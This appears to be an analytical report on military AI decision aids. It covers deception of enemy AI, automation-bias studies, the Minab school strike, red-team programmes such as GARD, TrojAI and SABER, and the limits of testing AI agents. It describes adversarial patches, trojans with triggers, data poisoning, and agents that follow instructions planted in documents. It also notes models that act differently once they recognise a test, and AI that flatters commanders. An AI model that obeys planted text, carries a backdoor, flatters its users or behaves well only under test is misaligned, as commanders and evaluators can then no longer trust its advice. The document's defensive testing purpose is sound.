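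The effect depends on how the enemy's aid treats missing data. One that works from a list like COA-GPT's may treat an area with no data as safe, which helps a force hiding there. An aid like the Chinese one may flag the gap and recommend a reconnaissance flight. If data is missing only from the southern bank, the enemy can tell from the gap where to look, so the defender would have to block data from the northern bank as well. The Chinese aid's ability to recall old reports during jamming is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears, because old reports do not replace new ones. Removing doctrine from the internet would also do little about copies that other countries already hold or models that have already trained on it.

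Inverse Logic means flooding the enemy's AI with unexpected behaviour. The Forge mentions decoys that the AI cannot classify, drones that imitate flocks of birds and false fleet movements. These are supposed to cause "analysis paralysis", in which each calculation takes so much computing that the enemy has to fall back on human judgement.

Most of this software does not freeze when it meets something strange. A typical image network does about the same amount of arithmetic on a strange picture as on an ordinary one, and is more likely to mislabel it than to stop. When the Marines somersaulted past a sensor, it kept running but failed to detect them. A language model that reasons before it answers may take longer over confusing reports, but its owner can limit how long it runs. A flood of objects can overload a headquarters through sheer numbers, whether or not the objects are absurd, as Russia's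 cheap decoys do to Ukraine's air defences.

Unexpected behaviour is also risky if real forces carry it out. In the reserve game, an attacker who tosses a coin to choose a bridge can count on success only 40% of the time, compared with 44% for the equilibrium mix. A stranger choice, such as crossing where there is no bridge, could defeat any aid's predictions and still fail. The essay's suggestions are safer when commanders use drones and false radio messages to create the surprise.

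The author acknowledges that Data Deserts could damage trust among allies, and that an AI might respond aggressively to erratic behaviour and speed up a conflict. The second risk is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI would be paralysed, and the essay cites no test in which a military system reacted with either paralysis or aggression.

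## Training commanders to judge and overrule machine advice

The brigade commander was right to overrule her decision aid and refuse to send her reserve north, because her engineers had told her that the bridge could no longer carry a tank. Usually she will have no such report. She may then accept the aid's advice too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

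Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting machine advice have both killed people. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

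Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commander makes an error of commission if she acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission if she fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Errors of omission are harder to train against because the commander has no advice to reject.

### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five planes with feedback, then judged ten more, each partly hidden and shown for 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

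In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting of AI than no course at all. But the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course.

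Switching is also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be right. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do barely better than chance can reasonably take advice, particularly from an aid that the researchers have described as extensively tested.

In the later study, which counted errors directly, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the plane against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the advice was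 wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly their adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

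West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study cannot show this. The cadets were already better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice planes compared with 52% for the public, and people who know the answer have less reason to follow wrong advice. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets took the test three years later than the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

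Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably misleading, because they count anyone who did not switch answers after correct advice as having rejected it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. That is close to the 516 analysed, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the aid gave the same answer from the start. A cadet who was right, saw the same answer from the aid and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The study does not show how often cadets reject correct advice that contradicts their own answer.

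Neither experiment tested errors of omission, serving commanders, or a language model that argues for its recommendation.

### When overruling helps

Suppose an officer overrules half of a decision aid's wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, and overruling always turns a wrong decision into a right one and vice versa. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the officer keeps 95% of its right recommendations (85.5% of all cases) and corrects half of its wrong ones (5% of all cases). Together they are right 90.5% of the time, half a percentage point more than the aid alone. If an enemy's deception cuts the aid's accuracy to 60%, they are right 77% of the time (57% plus 20%), so the officer adds 17 percentage points.

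A slightly more suspicious officer, who overrules 10% of right recommendations, can make things worse:

| Aid alone is right | Pair is right if the officer overrules 5% of right advice | Pair is right if the officer overrules 10% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 89.6% |

An aid that is right 90% of the time makes nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so an officer improves on it only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. The first officer, who is ten times as likely, barely improves on the aid, while the second, who is five times as likely, does worse than the aid alone. If the aid were right 99% of the time, an officer would have to be more than 99 times as likely, which few people could manage. The officer also doesn't know which row of the table applies, because an enemy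 will try to hide any deception.

The 77% figure is probably too optimistic, because it depends on her spotting half of the errors even when an enemy has designed them to look convincing. If she spots only a tenth of them, the pair is right 61% of the time, hardly more often than the deceived aid alone.

The example also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an aid proposes 100 strikes, ten of them mistaken, and the more suspicious officer stops five of the mistaken strikes and nine of the sound ones. By the count in the table she has done harm, but if the nine sound targets can wait a day and the five mistaken ones are full of civilians, she has done her job well. A commander should be more willing to overrule advice when acting on it wrongly would be irreversible and delay would do little harm.

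### Planted errors, stated reasons and practice without the aid

An officer has to learn to catch more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice, and she needs enough wrong advice to practise on. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, an officer who sees 50 recommendations in an exercise has a 36% chance of meeting no errors, and may learn that checking is a waste of time. Instructors can plant wrong recommendations in a fifth of cases, so that she meets about ten, but she may then be too suspicious of the real aid and reject good advice. Varying the error rate between exercises without telling her should reduce that risk.

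If officers give a reason for each override, instructors can tell judgement from luck. The engineers' message was a good reason to distrust the aid, whatever the enemy did next. A feeling that the map looked odd might turn out right, but others can't learn from it. But if only overrides need a written reason, accepting the advice becomes the easy choice for a tired officer, so instructors should also ask her to justify some acceptances.

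Officers also need practice without the aid, or they will lose the skill they need to judge it. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, Pfaff (2026) warns that cognitive skills can decay through reliance on AI and may be too difficult to regain when an officer needs them. A less demanding way to practice is to write down an answer before looking at the recommendation, much as the participants in both experiments did. This takes up some of the time the aid saves, but it makes the officer check the recommendation. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently, and that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can make misplaced trust worse.

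Feedback has to cover both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. If instructors praise officers only for catching planted errors, the two officers in the table get the same mark, although one of them makes a good aid worse. The difference between them is also hard to measure, because in an exercise with 20 right recommendations the first officer would reject one on average and the second two, which could easily be chance. Instructors would need several hundred recommendations per officer to tell them apart, so short computer drills work better for this than field exercises.

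These methods follow sensibly from the research, but neither aircraft experiment compared officers who had received such training with officers who had not.

### China's proposals

China's PLA Daily has called for similar training. In April 2025 it warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in an AI aid's training data, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. PLA Daily proposed adding deception scenarios to simulations and running wargames that team people with machines, so that officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice. Later commentary described wargames in which instructors can see when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

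Such articles show what Chinese military writers want, but not how many units train this way or whether the training works. The proposals, as Defense One describes them, focus on officers who fail to override bad advice. Officers trained only on that error might become too suspicious of machine advice, like the second officer in the table.

In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI that flatters its user a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026) in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A model may learn from people's feedback to give answers they like, even when these contradict the facts. In a headquarters, it could confirm a choice the commander has already made and leave out the alternatives. PLA Daily expects more miscalculations, losses and collateral damage as generative AI spreads through command and intelligence work. Liu reports no test of a military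 system.

Officers naturally check their judgment by seeing whether the machine agrees, but flattery makes that check less reliable. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60% chance of an attack in the north, and a machine that is right 80% of the time also predicts north. If the machine judges independently, its agreement should raise her estimate to 86%. If it repeats whatever view she expressed, she has learned nothing and should stay at 60%. If it echoes her half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, her estimate should rise to 69%.

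Training can deal with this fairly simply. The officer should write her own answer on paper and keep it out of the question she types. Instructors can also have two officers give the aid the same reports, with one hinting at an attack from the north and the other at an attack from the south. If the recommendation changes with the hint, both officers will see the fault for themselves.

### Judging the fit of person and machine

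Even when a decision aid does not flatter commanders, matching their experience is a poor test of its advice. Pfaff (2026) writes in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph that develops the article's argument, that trusting output for this reason can reinforce a commander's biases. Pfaff also finds the usual alternative, trusting a system because it has been reliable in the past, insufficient.

The argument depends on what the aid is for. If software labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can check the label against the image and retrain the software if it is wrong. Pfaff compares this to what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call a puzzle, which has a right answer. An enemy's intentions are closer to what they call a mystery, which more data may never settle. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though the aid chose it for bad reasons. A record of past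 successes is therefore weaker evidence of a planning aid's quality than of labelling software's.

Pfaff proposes asking how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits the situation it has to work in. This has three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the system detects the relevant facts and presents them in a form that people can understand. The brigade's map would do better here if it showed which woods nobody had searched.
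- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations. The staff should consider whether the tanks in the northern wood are a feint.
- Adaptive fit is whether the explanation and the plan change when new evidence arrives. If two days pass and the tanks have not refuelled, the staff should return to the question.

Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. In the monograph's opening example, software flags an oddly scattered group of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suspect that the group is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. Officers should therefore practise questioning an aid and revising its explanation, as well as accepting or rejecting its answer.

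Pfaff's approach addresses a weakness in the table above, which assumes that every recommendation is simply right or wrong. Pfaff compares trust in a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only need to be reliable enough for it to catch enough prey to survive. That standard suits a headquarters that makes many small decisions and learns from each. It is less helpful for a decision that a commander makes only once, such as which bridge to send a brigade's only reserve to, because the brigade may not get another attempt if the choice is wrong.

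Pfaff also cites the argument of John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The figures in the table allow a rough check by comparing two officers. One accepts everything from an aid that is right 99% of the time, while the other, the first officer from the table, watches an aid that is right 90% of the time. Under deception, both aids fall to 60%. The inattentive officer is then right 60% of the time and the attentive officer 77%, compared with 99% and 90.5% without deception. The attentive officer is therefore right more often only if the enemy deceives the aid in more than a third of decisions, so reliability is usually worth having. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is stronger if the enemy saves its deceptions for the decisions that matter most, as a competent enemy would.

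### The school at Minab

An aid can fail disastrously without any enemy deception. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal inquiry. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

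According to these officials, the school stood on land that the military had identified years earlier as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Builders had apparently finished separating the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

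The officials say some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, since software can work as designed while its users expect checks it doesn't perform. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

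If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the target was sound. Neither of the aircraft experiments could measure that kind of error. Exercises with planted wrong advice might miss it too, unless instructors also plant outdated records that the aid does not flag. Officers need to know exactly what their aid checks. The remark from 2019 would have been as useful as the engineers' message about the bridge, but it never reached the people choosing targets.

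The Pentagon had also cut several of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, so it is also unclear how much reliance on AI was to blame.

### Is there time to overrule?

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the systems had largely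 worked as programmed but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

Time pressure probably increases reliance on an aid. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. More of the aircraft was also hidden in those rounds, so the effect of time alone may be smaller.

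However, operators may review a target briefly even when they have time for a longer check. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on the likelihood that they belonged to an armed group, told The Guardian that he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025) quotes the officer as saying he had "zero added-value as a human". The Israeli military says that such tools are never the sole basis for choosing a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think it likely that the early reports of operators having only seconds were wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The officer's figures partly fit that view. Three dozen targets at 20 seconds each, for example, would take 12 minutes,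 so the officer could have spent longer on each one unless other duties filled the day.

Training individual officers will not help much if their superiors have set the pace or decided how much certainty is enough. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the fault to the organisation, rather than to an operator's bias, when standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Commanders therefore need to practise setting the pace as well as judging advice.

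Staff can also check targets before the shooting starts. The 1,000 targets took a day to strike, but a school built years earlier could have been removed from the list at any time. If each check takes 30 minutes, checking all 1,000 targets would take 500 working hours, or about 12 hours for 40 people. If there is time for only 100 checks and ten targets are wrong, checking at random will find one of them on average. But if eight of the ten are among the 100 targets whose records have gone longest without review, checking those first will find eight. The Minab site would probably have been near the top of a list ordered this way.

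## Red-team tests of a force's own AI systems

A commander under time pressure can check only a few of her decision aid's recommendations. Her force can look for the aid's faults much earlier by having an AI red team attack it before an enemy does.

### From a claim to a second attack

A test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the brigade's testers could claim that in daylight, with the drone below 500 metres, the labelling software mistakes no more than one decoy in 20 for a tank. "The aid resists deception" is too vague to test. Richard and colleagues point out that the testers also need an argument for why the test results should apply in the field. They consider that argument the weak point in the case for fielding AI agents.

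The testers then decide what the attackers know, what they may touch, and how much time and money they have. Attackers who can read the software's internal values will find faults quickly, but a real enemy may be unable to exploit some of them. Attackers who can only watch from a distance are more like the enemy but will miss more faults. It makes sense to start with full access and remove it step by step to see which attacks still work.

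Simulation is a cheap way to search for failures. A program generates a scene, records how confident the AI system is, varies the light or the camera angle, and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to a mistake. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that such a search could find failures caused by poor GPS or deliberate interference far more cheaply than field trials. But people have to search too, because a simulator contains only what its builders put in, and they would probably not have thought of the cardboard box that hid two Marines in the Squad X test.

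An attack that works on a computer may fail outdoors, as RAND's printed patterns did once the drone climbed above about 100 feet. The testers should repeat each promising attack in the field, in different weather and from different angles. They should also include runs without any attack, or they may blame the decoys for errors that fog caused.

Next, they measure the effect on the mission. Suppose the decoys fool the software in 90% of runs, and the staff act on the wrong recommendation in half of those. In a third of the cases where they act on it, the brigade loses a battle it would otherwise have won. The attack then changes the outcome in 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 15%, of runs. Halving any one of these rates halves the total. If staff had to check the bridges first, and so acted on wrong recommendations half as often, that would help as much as a software update that made the decoys work half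 as often.

A repair can therefore mean changing staff procedure or banning use of the aid at dusk, as well as retraining the software. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say organisations should track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix causes no new ones. They argue that red teaming without these steps is only for show.

Finally, the testers attack the repaired system. The old attack should now fail, but this is weak evidence that the system is secure, because Go programs that had learned to stop one attack lost to the next one. A new team that knows about the repair and has time to look for a way round it provides a much harder test.

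### GARD and TrojAI

The American programmes that developed methods for red-team tests began by examining AI models. DARPA (2019) created one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had defined in advance. GARD's standard example was an altered stop sign that a person would still recognise but a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

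GARD's researchers built Armory, a virtual testbed in which others can repeat the same attack against different defences. They also released a toolbox for evaluating and defending models, and a dataset of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns like those RAND tested. All three are public, according to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that by March 2024 DARPA had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office.

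Another US government programme, TrojAI, dealt with trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and later sets off with a trigger. For example, labelling software with a trojan might recognise every tank except those with a certain mark on the turret. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this unless the test images included the mark.

TrojAI first focused on detecting trojans and later put more emphasis on mitigating them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses the need for redundant defences and concludes that detection and mitigation are still hard enough to need more research. An armed force that buys a model therefore cannot rely on a test to prove that the model is free of trojans. It also needs to know who has had access to the model and its training data.

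### What SABER tests

DARPA's current programme runs the attacks outdoors against whole vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited companies to help build an AI red team for the Pentagon, with tools and procedures that other teams could copy.

SABER's premise is that nobody had demonstrated known laboratory attacks in operational settings. Researchers had mostly worked with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Even RAND's outdoor test with a Jeep assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detectors. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, concludes that the risks in battle "remain largely unknown".

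DARPA regards the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well such attacks work, and wants to know how close an enemy could get to that bound. But the bound may not cover combinations of attacks. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective contractors that no earlier work had combined physical tricks, AI attacks, hacking and electronic warfare in the way SABER intends. For example, an enemy who hacks a drone's database to learn how its software works could design a much better decoy.

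SABER has two exercises, one on the ground and one in the air. The slides of Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, compare them:

| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
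| Sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, laser rangefinder, radar | Optical camera, possibly thermal |
| Where the red team can expect it | On predictable paths | From any direction |

DARPA chose systems that armed forces could deploy within one to three years. The ground system may be a vehicle from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. A prospective bidder assumed this in a question, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected the assumption in its answer.

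The red team has to consider several sensors at once, since fooling the camera might not be enough. The team is also allowed to attack the AI's training data, the link from a sensor to the software, or the model itself, but it can't simply hack the steering, because that would reveal nothing about the AI.

DARPA plans to vary what the attackers know. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access, which in their usual meanings are:

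- White-box: the attackers can see the whole model, including its internal values.
- Gray-box: they know some of this, such as the design or the training data.
- Black-box: they can give the model inputs and see its outputs, but cannot look inside.
- Hidden-box: they cannot query the model and have to infer how it behaves from outside.

Under the solicitation, published about three weeks before the FAQ, attackers would receive no passwords or model weights in advance. That seems hard to reconcile with a white-box test, unless the attackers first steal the model or DARPA relaxes the rule for some runs. The comparison between access levels could be SABER's most useful result. Keeping a model secret can do a lot to protect it from an attack that works only with white-box access, but will not help against one that works with hidden-box access.

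### How SABER keeps score

DARPA measures the red team by a score that combines damage, time and cost:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A higher score means a more effective red team.

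Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the score is 1/0.425, or 2.35. DARPA wants the last experiment in each exercise to score 40% higher than the first, so if this were the first, the last would need 3.29. The team could reach that by slowing the vehicle to about 5 km/h, or by leaving it at 10 km/h and cutting the attack's time and cost by about 70%.

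The score can therefore rise 40% without any increase in damage. A cheap attack is still worrying, because an enemy can repeat it. Scores from the two exercises will also be hard to compare, because DARPA may change the weights and will decide how to scale time and cost only after each exercise's first experiment.

### Schedule and results so far

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, each exercise takes nine months, and the last two months are for writing up. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing methods, to set a baseline. DARPA hopes for improvements of 10%, 20% and 40% over this baseline in the other three.

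BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise would last until November 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests the programme may have started a few months after February.

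No results were public by early December 2026. Many may stay secret, because participants need security clearances and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish. SABER's premise therefore still holds on the public record, but it describes a lack of evidence and doesn't show that the attacks fail in the field.

SABER examines attacks but not defence. The red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners, who will have to make the repairs and arrange new attacks themselves. The programme also excludes generative AI, including the language models behind planning aids, so its results should reveal more about software that labels tanks than about software that recommends where to send the reserve.

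### What a clean result proves

Suppose the brigade's testers run 30 random trials of the labelling software and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 9.5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. They would need about 300 clean trials to lower this limit to 1%.

The calculation is valid only if each trial is drawn independently from the conditions in which the brigade will fight. Thirty runs over three days on one range may not meet that requirement. If the weather alone determines whether the software works, all the runs on one day succeed or fail together, so the testers have in effect run three trials. Three trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

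The limit from random trials does not hold when an enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose the software fails only when the sun is low and the tanks are under one kind of camouflage net, which happens in 1% of random scenes. Thirty random trials will miss the fault 74% of the time. But an enemy who knows about it will use that net and attack when the sun is low, and the software will fail every time.

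*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* argues that tests under ordinary conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. This is slightly too strong, because software that often fails without interference will probably fail against an enemy too. The claim is much more convincing when a model does well in ordinary tests than when it does badly.

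Having a red team choose the attacks makes the test harder, but it does not produce a reliable percentage of attacks that would succeed, because the attacks a team tries are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. The testers should instead report the effort and the result, for example that four people with black-box access spent two weeks and $200,000 on 30 attacks, and none of the attacks caused the staff to move the reserve. A commander can compare that effort with what she thinks the enemy could spend.

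Two red teams that work separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team therefore found 40% of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are 8/0.4, or 20, in total. Together the teams have found 14, so they have missed about six. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

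Failures are easier to interpret. One reproducible failure disproves the claim that a certain decoy never fools the software, while clean trials can only make the claim more plausible. Richard and colleagues cite the same rule from software testing, that tests can show the presence of faults but not their absence.

### Why AI agents are harder to test

In their review of August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether existing tests can cope with AI agents such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. They took 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO guidance, and extracted the 240 testing practices that they describe. For each practice they asked what testers have to assume about the system for the result to mean anything. This produced eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken all of them:

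| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| The system's behaviour falls into classes, and a few samples from each are enough | The agent can combine tools and actions in ways that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to search |
| The connected databases and tools are known before deployment | The agent may gain new tools and partners afterwards |
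| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small difference at one step changes all later steps |
| A result stays valid until someone declares a change to the system | The agent's memory alters its behaviour without any update |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work separately will work together | One agent's output becomes another's input, along with any errors |
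| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent's work is hard to follow and may move too fast |

One invented scenario illustrates the first assumption. An agent makes two proposals, one to move a maintenance unit and the other to move a unit that is screening the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who classes both as "move a unit" might sample only the first and miss that the agent would leave the attack unprotected.

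The second assumption matters when testers look for the cause of an error. If they add fog, the agent may respond by searching a different database. If its recommendation then gets worse, they cannot easily tell whether the fog or the database caused the decline. An enemy may also be able to plant text where the agent will find it. Language models sometimes follow instructions in a document they were only supposed to read, and checking the document's format will not reveal the problem.

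The limit of about 10% after 30 clean trials depends on the fourth assumption. The brigade's testers could make their trials more independent by wiping the agent's memory before each one, but they would then be testing it without the month of notes it would have when the brigade used it. Some models also show signs of recognising a test, so good behaviour during one may not continue in operations.

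Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from how agents work and ran no tests themselves. Much of the literature they used is older than the agents, and secret programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe. They also interviewed a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. The review is good evidence that the published methods rest on doubtful assumptions, but it does not measure how often agents fail.

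It also allows narrower claims. The brigade's testers could report that one version of the agent, with five named databases and a memory that operators wipe every night, recommended the same bridge in at least 90 of 100 repeats of a given situation. They could add that the result expires after 60 days, or as soon as someone connects another database. Richard and colleagues want expiry conditions like these, a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, and monitoring after the system enters service. The force would then have to keep renewing its decision to field an agent.

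### Who does the testing

SABER's red team combines contractors with government specialists, because few people understand image software, hacking, printing and radio jamming equally well. Its partners include U.S. Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's office for operational testing, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. When SABER began recruiting, the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and nowhere for them to practise physical and digital attacks together, Bastian reported in March 2025.

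Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that testing has been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could equally attack the sensors, the data or the surroundings. Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that red teaming began as a way to question a whole plan and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired. At the design stage, for example, a team would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much.

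Majumdar and colleagues mainly discuss commercial generative AI, and do not test whether broad red teams find more serious faults than narrow ones. But the strike on the school at Minab supports their argument, if the officials' account is right. A test of Maven's models alone would not have revealed that a database was unconnected, or that staff expected the software to check things it did not. SABER is broader than a model test because it covers sensors and data, and measures the effect on the decisions of the person supervising the machine. It does not cover how a headquarters sets its pace or who reviews old records.

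The US Army used to train people for that wider kind of questioning. In 2004, after planning failures in Iraq, it founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, which taught officers to recognise biases and challenge assumptions. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) recounts that the school closed in 2021 without a designated successor. The Army wanted to spend the school's $2.5 million elsewhere, according to a Forbes report that Oren cites. Oren found that the Army listed 235 red-team positions in September 2024 but had too few trained people, and regular Army officers no longer learn red-teaming in their standard courses.

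The school trained people to critique plans, so its closure does not explain why the Pentagon lacked AI red teams. Its graduates would still be useful in testing an AI aid, because they could question the claim the engineers chose to test. For example, if the engineers showed that the software rarely mistakes a decoy for a tank, a critic could ask why the staff assume that tanks opposite the northern bridge mean an attack there. Gerber makes a similar distinction between red teaming and wargaming. A plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a false assumption that both sides share.

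Gerber served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team doubted two assumptions behind the command's plans: that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after NATO's mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber does not list the team's mistakes, so these two correct warnings do not establish how often it was right. The more instructive point is that planners acknowledged the warnings but had no process for turning them into alternative plans and no duty to present them to decision-makers.

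Gerber proposes that commanders should have to hear a red team's findings, and that planners should record their reasons for setting any aside. American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule since 2015 for alternatives to their main assessments. The same rule would suit AI tests. If a red team shows that decoys can cause the brigade to move its reserve, an officer who still approves the AI aid for use should have to explain why in writing, and the brigade commander should receive a copy.

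## Exercises that train officers against AI opponents and AI-equipped forces

Reading a red team's findings shows a commander where her own decision aid is weak, but it doesn't give her practice against an enemy whose moves come partly or wholly from software. The US Marine Corps is now trying to provide some of that practice with a computer wargame.

### The Mindgame tournament

Marine Corps University scheduled its "Mindgame" tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Players compete online against an AI-controlled force in Command Professional Edition, a game that can simulate battles from the end of the Second World War to the near future. There are two scenarios, one between carrier strike groups and one with drone swarms. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI*, active and reserve troops, defence civilians, contractors and allied personnel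 could apply, and applicants who already knew the game had preference. No results were public on 5 December.

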